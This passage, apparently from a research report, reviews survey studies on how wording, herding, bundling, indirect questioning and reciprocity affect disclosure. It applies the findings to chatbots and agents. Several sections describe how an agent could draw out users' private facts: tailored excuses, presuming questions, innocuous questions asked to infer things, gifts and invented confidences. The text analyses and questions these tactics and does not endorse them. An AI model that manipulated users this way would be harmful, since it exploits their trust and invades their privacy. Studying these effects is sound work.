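The same thing may have happened in Tourangeau and Smith's experiment, in which people reported about twice as many sexual partners when they chose from a list of high numbers as when they chose from a list of low ones. Both lists had six options. Someone with three partners belonged in the fourth option on the low list, near the top of the range, but in the second on the high list. The high list could have made an honest answer less embarrassing, or it could have led people who weren't sure of their number to guess higher.

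Most people have little reason to hide an extra hour of television, which suggests that guessing matters too. If so, the list would affect both judgment and the final editing in the four-step account of how people answer. This makes it harder to tell which figure is more accurate. The usual rule of trusting the higher figure doesn't help, since people misreport sexual partners in both directions.

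An open question, where people supply their own number, avoids the hints in a list of answers. Yan recommends either an open question or a list with high numbers when asking how often people do something embarrassing, but the two can produce different results. In Tourangeau and Smith's experiment, the average answer to the open question was much closer to the average from the list with low numbers than to the average from the list with high numbers. Whether an open question gets higher numbers than a closed one therefore depends on the list.

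Norman Bradburn and Seymour Sudman compared open and closed questions about drinking and sex in experiments in the 1970s. People reported higher frequencies when they could give their own number, but the share who admitted the behavior at all hardly changed. The answer format apparently matters most once someone has admitted the behavior. A chatbot that offers a list of quantities may therefore influence users who have already mentioned drinking, but not those who deny drinking and never see the list.

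Open questions also have a drawback. Someone who can't remember may guess a round number, such as ten or fifty, which looks exact in a transcript.

### Hearing that others have admitted it

Saying that a behavior is common describes what people do, while saying that others have admitted it describes what people are willing to tell this particular questioner.

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, found that people disclosed more when they heard that earlier respondents had made sensitive disclosures, an effect they called herding. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein describe such an experiment in *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*. After answering each question, respondents saw what percentage of other participants had supposedly admitted the behavior, but did not know that the researchers had manipulated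 the figures. Those told that a majority had admitted questionable behavior became more willing to admit other kinds.

The effect carried over to other behaviors. A respondent who reads that most people have cheated on a partner becomes more willing to admit tax fraud, even though the figure contains no information about how common tax fraud is. This suggests that the figures changed people's sense of how much to disclose in such a survey. Two follow-up studies support this interpretation, as information about other people's disclosures affected how uncomfortable respondents felt about disclosing but not how they interpreted the questions.

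NBC News' *Why give up privacy?*, based on a prepublication copy of the report, describes how nearly 2,000 adults answered questions ranging from whether they had ever left a light on to whether they had slept with a friend's current partner. Those who thought others were admitting to a string of bad behavior were 27 percent more likely to reveal intimate details. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the comparison group admitted something, about 38 percent of this group would.

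According to NBC News, some participants saw figures suggesting that most people had denied the behavior or refused to answer. Those figures could have made them more guarded than they would have been with no figures, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Comparing the groups shows that the figures mattered, but not how much an encouraging figure increases admissions over a plain question.

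The invented figures made no detectable difference among the 13 percent of participants who refused to give the researchers an email address. This group was small, so an effect could have gone unnoticed, but it's plausible that people who already guard their details care less about what others reveal.

Nobody checked these admissions against records, so some participants may have admitted to things they had not done, in order to fit in. The low false-admission rates that Wolter and Diekmann found with plain questions don't rule this out, because their respondents had not read beforehand that most people say yes.

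Help Net Security's *Why people talk a good game about privacy* (2020) describes a later Penn State study of the beliefs that such messages appeal to. The researchers tested 12 kinds of appeal, including one to the "bandwagon heuristic", the belief that disclosing something is safe if most others do it. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, said that certain cues significantly increased the chance that people would give up private information such as phone numbers or social security numbers. Popularity is a poor guide to safety, because a leaked database exposes everyone in it.

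### What to expect from a chatbot

These experiments used fixed wording, and almost none of them involved a chatbot. They still support some predictions, which run here from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

1. Any numbers that a chatbot mentions will pull the user's answer toward them. "Is it two or three drinks a night, or more like eight?" should get higher answers than "Is it one drink a night, or maybe two?" Randomized experiments on two unrelated subjects found large differences of this kind, although they don't show which answers were true.
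2. Users who hear that most others have confided in the chatbot will admit more, even on other subjects. The evidence comes mainly from one research team, but it includes several studies and a plausible mechanism. The effect should be weakest for people who are already careful with their details.
3. Excuses and remarks that everybody does it will increase admissions on some topics and reduce them on others, with a small gain on average. A trial that covers only one topic could easily find no effect, or the reverse of what its designers expected.
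4. Presuming questions will increase admissions, but some of the additional ones will be false, especially from users who are in a hurry or want to please. This follows from how such questions work more than from measurements.

Unlike a printed questionnaire, a chatbot can also fit its wording to what the person has just said. The Duke voting question lists three excuses because its writer cannot know which one applies. If a user says they have slept badly since losing their job, a chatbot can reply that plenty of people drink more after a layoff and ask how much the user drinks in the evening. That reply combines a tailored excuse, a claim about what is normal and a presumption that the user drinks, and it may also sound like ordinary sympathy.

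The chatbot can also borrow the user's vocabulary, asking about "booze" if that was the user's word, and it can react calmly to the answer. Krumpal traces this part of the technique to fifteenth- and sixteenth-century manuals for priests, which told confessors not to show amazement, grimace or rebuke the penitent, whatever they heard. A paper form cannot react, and a human interviewer may flinch, but a chatbot can stay calm after every admission and then ask for more detail.

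Tailoring could strengthen all these devices, since an excuse that fits the user is easier to believe than a generic one. It could also weaken them, because a user may find it unsettling that a program has connected their insomnia with alcohol and wonder what else it has noticed. If the chatbot guesses wrong, the user can correct it, as Sheffield corrected Pomeroy, but a tired or compliant user may let the mistake stand.

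Survey experiments can't show whether a chatbot that fits its excuses to each user's situation would more often draw out the truth or just agreement, because everyone in a group gets the same words. To find out, researchers could randomize the chatbot's instructions instead of its exact sentences. One version would tailor its excuses and the other would use a stock excuse, while both asked for the same facts. Researchers could then check some of the answers against records to tell true admissions from mere agreement.

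## Asking for one thing under cover of another

A user who gets a sympathetic, well-fitted question about their drinking still knows what the chatbot is asking about and can decline to answer. Declining is harder when the request is attached to something else the user wants or is busy with. Bundling means attaching a sensitive request to another question, task or purpose so that the person doesn't consider it on its own. Survey researchers have used bundling to draw out admissions, but also to protect respondents by making it impossible to tell what any one of them has done.

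### Four kinds of bundling

Users can disclose sensitive information as a by-product of a task. An agent might offer to work out what salary a job seeker should ask for, and suggest starting from their last payslip. The job seeker, who is thinking about what to ask for, then discloses their previous salary and everything else on the payslip.

An agent can also put two questions in one sentence, such as "When did you leave your last job, and was it for health reasons?" Questionnaire writers avoid this because they can't tell which question a "yes" answers. Chatbot users reply in their own words, which mostly removes that confusion, but the effect on disclosure is hard to predict. Someone who gives only the date may feel pressed to fill the visible gap, but can also let the health question drop without having to refuse it. The trials described later include chatbots that ask several questions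 in one turn.

An agent can include a sensitive question among harmless ones. If it asks for the user's languages, software skills, prescription medicines and preferred working hours, someone hurrying through the list may disclose the medicines as readily as the rest.

One consent can cover several purposes. A job seeker who accepts the terms of service to get a résumé may also be letting the operator store the conversation and use it for advertising. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, note that companies share ChatGPT histories with researchers, release them as public datasets, keep them under court order and prepare them for advertising. Every question in the job seeker's conversation may be necessary for the résumé, but the user hasn't weighed the other uses, and the law has its own rules on whether such consent is valid.

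Researchers have tested these practices very unevenly. The clearest experiment concerns disclosure as a by-product.

### A rating that gives the answer away

For the first experiment in *Strangers on a Plane*, John and colleagues recruited 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website through a link titled "Test Your Ethics" on a science columnist's blog. The researchers told participants that they would rate how unethical various behaviors were and say whether they had done each one, explaining that people's own conduct influences their judgments. The ethics theme was a cover story to keep attention away from privacy, but people who admitted a behavior did tend to judge it less harshly, consistent with the stated reason.

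All participants rated 16 behaviors. Seven were tame, such as littering, and nine were intrusive, such as cheating on a tax return. One group also had to answer yes or no to "Have you done this behavior?" The other group instead saw the rating scale twice, once for people who had ever done the behavior and once for people who never had, and could fill in only one. Their choice of scale revealed whether they had done the behavior, but making it felt like part of giving an opinion.

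On average, participants admitted to 24 percent of the intrusive behaviors when they answered through the rating, compared with 19 percent when they answered directly. For the tame behaviors the difference was not statistically significant. Here are three of the intrusive ones:

| Percent who admitted it | Direct question | Through the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about their own or their family's income | 28.9 | 41.3 |
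| Cheating on a tax return | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| Sex with a friend's partner | 15.5 | 11.4 |

The first two differences are significant and the third is not. Of the nine intrusive items, five showed a significant increase and none showed a significant decrease.

The two versions differed in more than directness. The rating version asked about people who had "EVER" done the behavior, and the direct question left that word out. Someone who fudged one tax return thirty years ago could honestly answer the two versions differently. The tame items offer a check on this. "EVER" could just as easily prompt someone to count a piece of litter dropped long ago, but admissions of tame behavior did not rise.

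Another possibility is that some people confessed by accident. The scale for people who had done the behavior came first on the page, so someone in a hurry could have used it by mistake. Such slips might account for a small change on a rare behavior, such as the rise in admissions of false insurance claims from 2.6 to 6.2 percent. They can't easily account for the 12-point rise for lying about income, because slips that common should also have raised admissions of sleeping with a friend's partner.

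Nobody could check whether the extra admissions were true. John and colleagues suggest that if they were, blood donation clinics might use the same approach to ask donors about HIV.

This experiment supports the prediction that users will disclose more when the disclosure is a step in some other task, but only about facts they might otherwise hide. The evidence is one study of newspaper readers with a five-point effect. The study did not test the effect of placing sensitive items among harmless ones, because both groups saw the same mixed list, which never had more than two items of the same intrusiveness in a row. But a chatbot can offer more tempting tasks than an ethics quiz. A user who wants a household budget needs the task done, and the budget requires some of the figures the chatbot asks for.

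### Bundling that protects the person who answers

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed using chance to disguise the answer to a sensitive question. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have evaded tax. They give each respondent a spinner that points to "evaded tax" with probability p and to "never evaded tax" otherwise. The respondent spins it where the interviewer can't see, and says yes if it points to the group they belong to and no if it doesn't. An evader and an honest taxpayer can both truthfully say yes, depending on the spin.

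The interviewer can't interpret any single answer, but the total still contains the information:

estimated share = (share who say yes + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

The crosswise model is a later variant with the same equation, in which a birthday question replaces the spinner.

If p = 0.7 and 42 percent of respondents say yes, the estimated share of tax evaders is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1), or 0.12 / 0.4, which is 30 percent. In a sample of 1,000 people, that means 300 evaders, of whom 210 say yes, and 700 honest taxpayers, of whom 210 also say yes. A yes therefore raises the chance that a respondent evaded tax from 30 percent to 50 percent, which is some exposure but far from a confession. A no lowers the chance to about 16 percent.

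Researchers choose p, and with it how much each person reveals. At p = 1 the spinner always points to "evaded tax", so the procedure becomes a direct question. At p = 0.5 the answers contain no information about anyone, and none about the group either. Warner describes the burden of cooperating as passing from the respondent to the interviewer as p moves from 1 toward 0.5, because the interviewer has to find more respondents. The sampling variance of the estimate is

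π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/[n(2p − 1)²]

where π is the true share and n the number of respondents. The first term is the ordinary variance of a survey percentage, and the second is the price of the spinner. With the figures above, the second term is more than six times as large as the first, so researchers would need about seven times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered truthfully.

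Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Warner considered a case with 1,000 respondents, 60 percent of whom have the trait. If 10 percent of those with the trait deny it when asked directly, a spinner with p = 0.7 reduces the mean square error, which combines bias and random error, to 40 percent of what the direct question gives. If only 5 percent deny it, the direct question does better. Both results assume everyone tells the truth when using the spinner.

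The item count technique, which political scientists call a list experiment, hides each respondent's answer in a total. *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys* (Jann, Krumpal and Wolter, 2019) describes the usual form, in which researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group gets a short list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have driven after drinking too much". Respondents say only how many of the statements apply to them. If the short-list group averages 1.80 and the long-list group 1.95, the researchers estimate that 15 percent of respondents have driven after drinking too much, though some of the difference may be due to chance.

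A count reveals a respondent's answer to the sensitive statement only when it is zero or the full number. Someone to whom every statement on the long list applies has to report the full number, so researchers need harmless statements that rarely all apply to one person. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Experimental Survey Studies*, by Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, describes a variant that replaces the statements with people. Respondents think of three acquaintances and say how many of the four people, including themselves, have ever taken cocaine.

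The item count technique is also imprecise. It may reduce bias, but it increases variance (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020). If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a survey of 1,000 people split evenly between the lists has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. In the same survey, a direct question about something that 15 percent of people have done would have a margin of about 2 points.

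### How well the protection works

Both methods help on average, but their results vary widely between studies. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) includes six studies in which researchers already knew that every respondent had the trait they were asking about. On average, 38 percent of the answers were wrong with randomized response, compared with 49 percent with other methods. In one of the six, about half of the answers were wrong with randomized response, compared with 75 percent in ordinary interviews and 81 percent on a computer. In another, 28 percent were wrong with randomized response, compared with only 16 percent in an interview.

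The technique seems to help more as the topic gets more sensitive, according to Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues. They also point out that respondents have to understand and follow the procedure on top of the four usual steps of answering a question. Each extra step is a chance to make a mistake or cheat.

Everybody in those six studies had the trait, so the studies could detect false denials but not false admissions. Höglinger and Jann designed an experiment that could detect both. They recruited 6,505 people online, gave them a chance to win two dollars in a dice game and later asked whether they had played honestly. In one version, players privately predicted the roll of a die and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats, but they knew that a sixth of predictions should come true by luck. From the number of wins reported above that,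 they worked out that about a quarter of the players had cheated.

When asked directly, only about 10 percent of the cheats confessed. Two standard forms of randomized response did not significantly improve on this. With the crosswise model, nearly 30 percent of the cheats confessed, but about 11 percent of the honest players did too, apparently by accident. The crosswise model's estimate came closest to the true cheating rate, but none of the methods classified more people correctly than the direct question did. Wolter and Diekmann also found false admissions when they asked about rare diseases. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) defend the crosswise model against the charge that random answers explain its high estimates.

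An anti-abortion referendum provided a more favorable test of indirect methods. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked people how they had voted and compared the estimates with the official result. Direct questions considerably underestimated the votes against the measure. Indirect methods came much closer, and randomized response was among the least biased. Because the study compared totals, false admissions and false denials could partly cancel out.

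*A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (Li and Van den Noortgate, 2022) combined 246 results from 54 studies. On average, respondents were 8.9 percentage points more likely to select the sensitive item than with direct questions. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in a meta-analysis also titled *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, analyzed 303 results and found an advantage too, but it varied too much for a researcher to count on it in the next study. All the studies they analyzed relied on the rule of thumb about higher admission rates, which failed with the crosswise model. An average gain of about 9 points is smaller than the margin of error in the 1,000-person example above, so some of the disagreement between studies is probably noise.

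Randomized response and item counts bundle a sensitive question with something else, but they do nearly the opposite of what an extracting chatbot does. A respondent using a spinner knows that the survey is about tax evasion, and the interviewer never learns whether that respondent evaded tax. With extraction, the chatbot's operator learns the fact about a particular user, who may not have noticed the request.

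By this standard, the ethics rating counts as extraction, even though researchers used it for science. Each participant's choice of scale revealed just as much as a direct yes or no would have, and 88 percent of participants had already given an email address. The same distinction applies to what operators need. An operator who only wants to know how many users drink heavily could have its agent use an item count, but that method wouldn't help an operator who wants to know which users do.

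The protection also depends on not combining a person's answers. If the respondent who said yes spins again for the same question and says yes a second time, the chance that they evaded tax rises from 50 percent to 70, and a third yes would raise it to 84. Item counts have a similar weakness. Jann and colleagues describe a version by Gaia and Al Baghal in which the same people get the short list and the long list in different rounds of a survey. If someone's harmless answers stay the same between rounds, subtracting one count from the other reveals their answer to the sensitive item.

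### When nobody asks the sensitive question

Clues also accumulate in ordinary conversation, where each message may reveal less than a single answer under Warner's method. A user mentions the school run in one chat, complains about night shifts in another, and asks in a third how long a rash takes to clear. A reader who has all three can make a fair guess at the user's family situation and line of work. Language models can make such guesses quickly and for a great many users.

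This kind of inference bypasses the editing step, because people have no reason to edit an answer about the school run if they don't realize it bears on anything else.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can anticipate such inferences. They showed 240 Americans short comments written by a language model, each of which let a model infer one personal attribute, such as age, income or relationship status. Participants judged which of eight attributes someone could infer, and did only slightly better than chance. Once they knew the answer, nearly half were concerned about including such a text in a chatbot conversation.

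The participants then tried to rewrite the comments so that a model could no longer infer the attribute, and succeeded 28 percent of the time. ChatGPT did better, and Rescriber, a tool built to remove personal details, did worse. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy, presumably because the new wording still contained the revealing fact. Making the text vaguer or more general worked better. People may be better judges of their own messages than of a stranger's, but the researchers had told these participants which attribute to protect, an advantage chatbot users lack.

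*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, examines how much one conversation reveals. No human users took part. The researchers drew 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person in a chat about feeling low, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default. A second model, which had not seen the profile, played a supportive chatbot. The researchers then gave the transcript to a model and asked it to infer 21 attributes.

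On average, the model recovered 33 percent of a profile with its first guess at each attribute, and 41 percent with three guesses at each. The chats were short, averaging about 12 messages from the simulated user, and longer ones revealed only slightly more. In the worst case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes with three guesses at each. They described a 43-year-old woman in medical practice who lived with her child and had anxiety and depression.

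Much of what the model recovered was the subject of the conversation. It correctly identified the person's mental health condition on its first guess in 92 percent of the chats, which is unsurprising when someone is telling a chatbot about feeling low. The other attributes are better evidence of what people disclose incidentally. The model correctly identified whether the person had children in 45 percent of the chats, their age in 41 percent and their occupation in 29 percent. Even these figures combine inferences with facts the simulated user stated outright.

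The simulated users revealed about as many attributes as patients in real counseling transcripts, roughly nine, but different ones. The severity of the person's depression came through in 86 percent of the simulated chats and 27 percent of the real sessions, while the person's sex came through in 25 percent of the simulated chats and 86 percent of the real sessions. The study therefore probably overstates how much real users would reveal about their mental health and understates how much they would reveal about who they are.

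Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers deleted messages in which users directly described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to infer such details from the remaining messages. They scored its guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to a perfect 1 and combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of each group's members correctly identified.

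| | Always guessing the most common answer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

For country and gender, the model typically needed only the first 5 percent of a person's history to make a correct guess that it kept as it read on. The score for country probably makes the inference look subtler than it was, because the filter did not look for place names and most Brazilians revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. The gender result is more informative, because the researchers had removed what users said about their gender and the model still did far better than it would have by always guessing the same one.

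The model recognized 89 percent of the men but only half of the women, and it did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It missed nearly half of the Pakistanis, often taking them for Americans or Britons. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found that it tended to associate technical topics with men, fluent English with Americans and an interest in current technology with youth. An operator's files may thus list a Pakistani woman who asks about software as an American man. If the agent had asked her, she could have refused to answer or corrected a mistake, but she has no chance to do either when it guesses.

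These results complicate the survey researchers' idea of a sensitive question. A question about someone's commute isn't intrusive or embarrassing, and the answer poses little risk by itself, so Tourangeau and Yan's account wouldn't class it as sensitive. But if an agent asks it to work out where the user lives, that is still extraction, because the agent is trying to learn something the user's purpose doesn't require. The chatbots in these studies had no such aim, and the models that made the inferences read the conversations only afterward. An agent that chose harmless questions for what the answers would reveal could presumably infer more, but these studies didn't test how much more.

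## Giving something before asking

An agent doesn't need to disguise a question if the user already feels inclined to answer it, and giving the user something first can make them more inclined. People tend to respond to a gift, a confidence or sympathy by disclosing something themselves, a tendency called reciprocity. For example, someone who mentions their divorce to a new colleague will often hear something personal in return.

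### What counts as a gift

Suppose an agent wants to know what a job seeker earned in their last job. Offering a report on local salaries in return for the figure would be a trade, because the job seeker gets the report only by answering. With a gift, the agent hands over the report before asking, and the job seeker keeps it whether or not they answer. Any pressure to answer then comes from the job seeker's own sense of fairness.

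People can be suspicious of payment for private information. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Andrade and others (2002) in which people saw the money as a decoy, worried more about their privacy and held back.

Rapport is the ease and liking that build up over a conversation. Ten minutes of joking about bad bosses can create it without giving the job seeker a favor to return. An agent can also give a reason for its question, for instance that employers in this field ask about previous salary. A reason may persuade the job seeker that answering is useful or safe, but it doesn't oblige them to give anything back. Real conversations and many experiments mix favors, rapport and reasons, which makes the experiments' results hard to interpret.

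### A computer that talks about itself

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had computers ask people for intimate information. Some people saw only the questions, while others read something about the computer before each one. In one example, which Themistocleous and colleagues reproduce, people read that the computer could run at up to 266 MHz, but that most people's applications didn't need such speeds, so it "rarely gets used to its full potential". They were then asked about their biggest disappointment in life.

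People revealed more about themselves when the computer offered information first. The order of the questions also mattered. Moon argued that easy questions prepare people for intimate ones, while an abrupt start disrupts the gradual exchange that reciprocity depends on. Later experiments have produced conflicting results about the best order. A second experiment by Moon provided evidence that an intimate exchange with a computer affects how consumers behave in later interactions.

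The message about processor speed is nearly worthless as a gift, because nobody can use the information. But it describes unfulfilled potential, which is close to the theme of the question that follows and may remind people of their own. It also makes the conversation longer and the question less sudden. Any of these could have made people reveal more.

Later studies of chatbots mostly found the same effect. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, a 2024 overview, describes a study in which people disclosed more to a mental health chatbot that disclosed information about itself. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), a chatbot talked with people about movies and COVID-19. People's disclosures were deeper when the chatbot's were, and the effect was stronger for COVID-19, probably because people living through the pandemic had more to confide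 about it than about a film.

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) points out that the benefits of an agent's disclosure depend on whether it is relevant and appropriate. Earlier experiments typically compared generic emotional statements with generic factual ones, without tailoring them to the user's concern. A chatbot built on a language model can tailor its disclosures, so the older results may understate the effect.

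Sharing a confidence may prompt more disclosure when the conversation is in text. *From perception to behavior* proposes that people see a partner's first disclosures as more intimate in text chat than face to face, and reply with more intimate disclosures of their own. However, this theory is about conversations between people.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Onboarding With a Chat* (Adam and Klumpe, 2019) reports a randomized experiment with 2,095 visitors to a German startup's platform. Some visitors saw requests for information on a static page and others in a conversation. In both formats, the platform gave some visitors information about itself before asking for theirs. These visitors were more likely to disclose information, and the increase was larger in the conversation.

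### Reasons and useful information

In 2010, Zimmer and colleagues compared three ways of asking a question: after a statement that justified it, after a statement that didn't, and with no statement at all. Themistocleous and colleagues give the example of the health website WebMD, which justifies asking for a user's gender by first explaining that many medical issues are specific to one gender. In the 2010 study, people disclosed more when the question was justified than in the other two conditions. Justification also had the strongest effect on the link between what people intended to disclose and what they did disclose.

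In another of Zimmer's justifications, respondents were told that people should see a doctor at least once a year, then asked how long it had been since their last visit. This makes the question seem sensible, but it also shows people which answer is respectable. Someone who hasn't seen a doctor in six years now has a reason to report a shorter gap. The justification might therefore raise the response rate while making the answers less truthful.

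Themistocleous and colleagues tried the same three approaches on 1,276 people in the UK. A fictional company that collected personal data asked them 18 questions, on subjects from consumption choices to sexual preferences and serious illness. Everyone could choose not to disclose. For a question about trips abroad, the justification was that the company wanted to send travel offers, and the unrelated statement was that it operated in 17 countries.

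| Statement before each question | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| A reason for the question | 93.3% |
| An unrelated fact | 90.9% |
| None | 92.0% |

The average number of questions people answered differed by less than half a question between those who read a reason and those who read an unrelated fact. People answered most questions regardless of what they read, which left little room for improvement. The study also counted false answers as disclosures.

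The published significance tests don't fit these averages. They give a borderline-significant p-value of 0.05 for the 1.3-point gap between a reason and no statement, but 0.997 for the 1.1-point gap between no statement and an unrelated fact. The groups were almost the same size, so gaps that similar can't have such different p-values, and at least one figure must be wrong. It seems safe to conclude only that reasons helped slightly, if at all, and that irrelevant facts did not help.

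That last finding seems to conflict with Moon's, since a processor's speed is no more relevant to life's disappointments than a list of countries is to travel plans. But Moon's computer disclosed something like a shortcoming, while the fictional company's statement reads like an advertisement. Moon also asked at least some open questions, and counting only whether people answered would miss how much they revealed.

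A 2024 study by Adam and Benlian comes closest to testing a real gift. According to Themistocleous and colleagues, it found that chatbots that first gave people useful information, such as email addresses of value to them, were more likely to get the person's own email address than chatbots that gave nothing. This supports the prediction that users will give contact details in return for help. It is weaker evidence about whether they would disclose drug use or debts, which they have more reason to hide. It also doesn't prove that people felt indebted, since someone who has just received useful information may leave an address in the hope of getting more.

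### Attention as a gift

Listening can also be a gift. People show they are listening with short signals such as "uh-huh" or "oh no", by paraphrasing the speaker, and by asking about what the speaker said. A follow-up question both shows attention and requests more information. If a user mentions a difficult boss, an agent can offer sympathy and ask about health by replying, "That sounds exhausting. Is it affecting your sleep?"

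Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) tested the first two of these in *A Robot That Listens*. Sixty people answered nine questions from a robot, starting with whether they would like to be famous and ending with whose death in their family would disturb them most. For 20 people, the robot only asked the questions. For another 20, it also gave listening signals that matched the emotional tone of what they were saying. For the last 20, it gave the signals and followed each answer with a short reply, generated by a language model, that reflected the person's feelings without judging them.

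The researchers told the model not to ask questions in these replies, so the experiment tested acknowledgment without follow-up questions. One participant still praised the robot for "asking insightful questions", perhaps meaning the scripted ones.

A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 3 for how much information, thought and feeling it revealed. Two people had scored a tenth of the answers, and the model's scores agreed with theirs reasonably well. These are the medians:

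| | Questions only | Listening signals | Signals and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of utterances | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 |
| Information (1–3) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| Thoughts (1–3) | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| Feelings (1–3) | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.76 |

People talked far more to the robot that gave signals and replies than to the one that only asked questions. The evidence for deeper disclosure is much weaker. None of the three disclosure scores differed significantly between the groups. A separate trend test found that the scores for information and feelings rose across the groups, but the p-values of 0.049 and 0.046 were just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

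People who got replies rated the robot's listening 3.4 out of 4, compared with 2.45 for the robot that only asked. But the median rating for closeness to the robot was 2 out of 7 in every group, and ratings of its empathy didn't differ significantly either. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect on closeness or empathy.

Listening signals may not need to show understanding to work. Tran and colleagues cite an experiment by Cho and others (2022) in which an Alexa device gave these signals at nearly random moments, and people still disclosed more and felt more supported. The 2024 overview of health messaging describes a study of text chatbots in which people gave more informative and relevant replies to a chatbot that listened actively than to one that gave generic responses.

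### Whether people tell a friendly interviewer the truth

Survey researchers have had reason to distrust rapport. A respondent who likes the interviewer may try harder to remember and be more willing to continue, but also has more reason to care what the interviewer thinks. In 1968, Carol Weiss compared what mothers on welfare in New York told interviewers with official records. Mothers with better rapport gave more false answers that made them look good.

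Stocké's model of misreporting would predict this if friendliness increases people's wish for approval more than it reduces their fear of a bad reaction. They may then talk at length about their children and work but leave out their drinking. Zhu and Broadbent found a similar split with humanlike animated agents.

In two studies by Sohn, Siemon and Morana, merely having a live chat on a website reduced how much visitors later disclosed there. Visitors disclosed a narrower range of information when a human ran the chat than when an AI did. The survey evidence therefore predicts that a chatbot's sympathy will lead to longer conversations more reliably than to embarrassing admissions. The 502-person trial, which included a sympathetic chatbot, tests this more directly.

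### Four explanations

The simplest explanation of reciprocity is that people who receive something feel obliged to give something back, and a disclosure is an easy thing to give a chatbot. Adam and Benlian's result fits this explanation well, but Moon's fits less well because a fact about processor speed should create little obligation. If obligation is the cause, people should disclose more after receiving a more valuable gift, and only to the giver.

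In a review published in 2000, Nass and Moon argued that people apply well-practiced social habits such as politeness and reciprocity to computers without thinking, and that they don't have to believe the computer is a person or has feelings to do so. This would explain how people could feel indebted to a computer. Adam and Klumpe's experiment offers some support, since information from the platform had more effect in a conversation, where social habits are more likely to apply. But Sohn and colleagues' live chat suggests that people who respond socially may feel shy as well as grateful.

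Another possibility is that the gift makes disclosure seem safer or more normal. A chatbot that mentions a weakness shows that weaknesses are acceptable to discuss, and one that explains its question seems to have nothing to hide. This would explain why relevance matters and why reasons work better than unrelated facts. However, the 2024 overview describes work by Sundar and others in which people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they believed that machines handle information more securely. If so, confidences that make a chatbot seem more human could also make it seem less safe.

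The last explanation is that gifts lengthen the conversation. In the robot experiment, people produced about two and a half times as many utterances with signals and replies as with questions alone. If they revealed one sensitive fact per hundred utterances in both cases, the longer conversations would yield two and a half times as many facts without people being any less guarded. This can't explain the results of Themistocleous and colleagues, who asked everyone the same 18 questions and counted how many they answered. It could explain much of the extra disclosure in an open-ended chat, where nobody fixes the number of questions or the length of the answers.

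### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate them by keeping the questions fixed and changing only what comes before. An agent would ask every user the same ten sensitive questions, on subjects such as university grades, where researchers could check the answers against records. Each user would first get one of five openings: useful advice, a statement about the agent itself, a reason for the questions, some neutral text, or nothing. The four texts would be equally long. For half the users, a different agent from the same operator would then take over and ask the questions.

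| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Advice increases disclosure, but much less when a new agent asks |
| Safety | A reason increases disclosure, whichever agent asks |
| Longer conversation | All four texts increase disclosure by about the same amount |

Researchers could test whether people reciprocate with computers out of social habit by repeating the experiment with the same wording on a static web form. If so, advice should have less effect on the form than in a chat.

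With ten groups, such an experiment would need almost 8,000 people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in disclosure from 50 to 60 percent, researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups. Showing that this rise disappears when a new agent asks takes nearly 780 per group, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. Smaller studies can show that a gift increases disclosure, but they will rarely have enough people to show why.

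Checking answers against records matters because the explanations also imply different levels of honesty. A user who feels safe has less reason to lie, but one who feels indebted and still embarrassed could reciprocate with a harmless half-truth.

### When a machine has nothing to confide

A machine can tell users true things about itself, which partly answers the objection that any confidence it offers must be false and that people should see through it. Moon's computer offered technical facts and did not claim to have had human experiences such as a childhood or heartbreak. A chatbot could likewise say truthfully what it does badly, how long the operator keeps conversations, or who can read them. Some of those facts would make users more careful, so an operator intent on extracting disclosures would have little reason to include them.

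The objection is also a weak prediction of how users will behave. If Nass and Moon are right that people reciprocate out of habit, a personal disclosure can prompt one in return even from someone who knows it comes from a program. A user who knows that a chatbot has never lost a job may still respond when it says that losing one must be frightening.

The objection is sound, though, as a criticism of the exchange. When two people exchange confidences, each learns something they could misuse, and that shared risk is part of what makes it reasonable to continue. A chatbot that claims to have struggled with debt has no reputation or money to lose, so a user who responds to its made-up story by disclosing their own debts takes the risk alone.

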